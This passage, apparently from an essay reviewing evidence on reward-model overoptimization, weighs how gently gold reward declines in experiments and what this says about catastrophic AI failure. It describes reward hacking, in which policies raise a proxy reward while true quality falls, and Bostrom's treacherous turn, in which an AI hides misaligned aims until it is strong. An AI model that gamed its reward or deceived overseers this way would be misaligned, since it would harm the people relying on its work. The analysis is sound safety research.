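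Finding that the decline gets steeper as policies become more capable would be more informative than finding another gentle curve. Suppose this trend has a 60 percent probability of appearing if sharp failure comes later, and a 20 percent probability otherwise. Someone who thinks sharp failure is 50 percent likely would then raise that estimate to 75 percent if the trend appeared and lower it to about 33 percent if it didn't. Raychev and colleagues saw the largest policy trained by a reasoning judge decline earliest, but this is only a hint because they had one run per size.

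A catastrophe can happen without a sharp failure. In Christiano's first scenario, the loss builds up slowly but still ends up very large. We would expect a gentle decline in that scenario too, so the gradual curves are not evidence against it. They are evidence against sudden failure, but only weak evidence against extreme failure.

### What the predictors said in advance

Texts written before the measurements mostly support the probability of 0.9, which would be less convincing if people had chosen it only after seeing the curves. Bostrom, Russell, and Amodei and colleagues all expected less trouble from weak systems than from strong ones, and a system planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would behave well while it was weak.

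None of these writers, however, predicted a gentle decline in weak systems. Bostrom's weak system tells jokes to make people smile, and Amodei and colleagues thought weak systems might not have the problem. In the experiments, gold reward fell even in language models with well under a billion parameters. The failure appeared in weaker systems than these texts might suggest, and it was far milder than the failures the writers feared in strong ones. The closest match is Christiano's account of proxies that work for a while and then gradually stop working, but it concerned a whole society over many years.

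The specific warnings against extrapolating these curves came later. Gao and colleagues published theirs together with the data, so it can't count as a prediction that the data confirmed, though that doesn't make it wrong.

A theory that allows weak systems to work well, decline gently or fail in harmless ways can't gain much support from any of these results. If small systems reveal little about powerful ones, the fall in gold reward and its gentleness are both weak evidence, so it is hard to justify citing the fall as strong evidence for catastrophe while dismissing the gentleness as irrelevant.

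### From a low gold reward to harm in the world

Even a very low gold reward would not by itself be a catastrophe, because gold reward doesn't measure lost money, injuries or deaths. On the scale Gao and colleagues used, a gold reward of −2 means that a response is two standard deviations worse than the initial policy's average.

The scale also becomes less informative as responses get worse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response 10 points behind another loses more than 99.99 percent of comparisons, so one 20 points behind can hardly lose more often. A useless recipe and a poisonous one might both lose every comparison with a good recipe, but the poisonous one would do far more harm to someone who followed it.

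The unlimited loss in the fitted formulas therefore doesn't imply unlimited harm. The two formulas also give very different gold rewards far outside the tested range. If a curve peaks at 10 nats with a gain of 1, the best-of-n formula gives −80 at 1,000 nats, while the reinforcement-learning formula gives −13. Rafailov and colleagues found that curves of both shapes fitted their data about equally well, so a good fit near the peak doesn't show which extrapolation to trust, if either.

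The harm from a bad response depends on where the system acts. A person can throw away a bad summary but may not be able to undo a trade or a collision. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., conference version) mentions self-driving vehicles, algorithmic trading and content recommendation as settings where unintended outcomes can be catastrophic.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that does nothing leaves the grid unchanged, and one that acts at random will probably cause only small problems, because it takes skill even to write a change that the engineers accept. To cause a catastrophe, the agent would have to be good at its work while pursuing the wrong objective.

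Many overoptimized language models do not meet this condition. Neither Stiennon and colleagues' most optimized policy nor the policy from Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run could have carried out a complicated plan. The traffic policy that stopped cars on the ramp is closer to what Marklund and colleagues fear, since it skillfully controlled the cars to raise the wrong reward.

A high average gold reward doesn't rule out serious harm. Suppose an agent's actions each have a gold reward of 1, except for one in 10,000 that has a gold reward of −10. The average is 0.9989, which would look the same as 1 on a graph. If each bad action costs $1 million, the average loss is $100 per action. Another model might write summaries that people delete after a few seconds, and do far less harm than the agent despite an average gold reward of −2.
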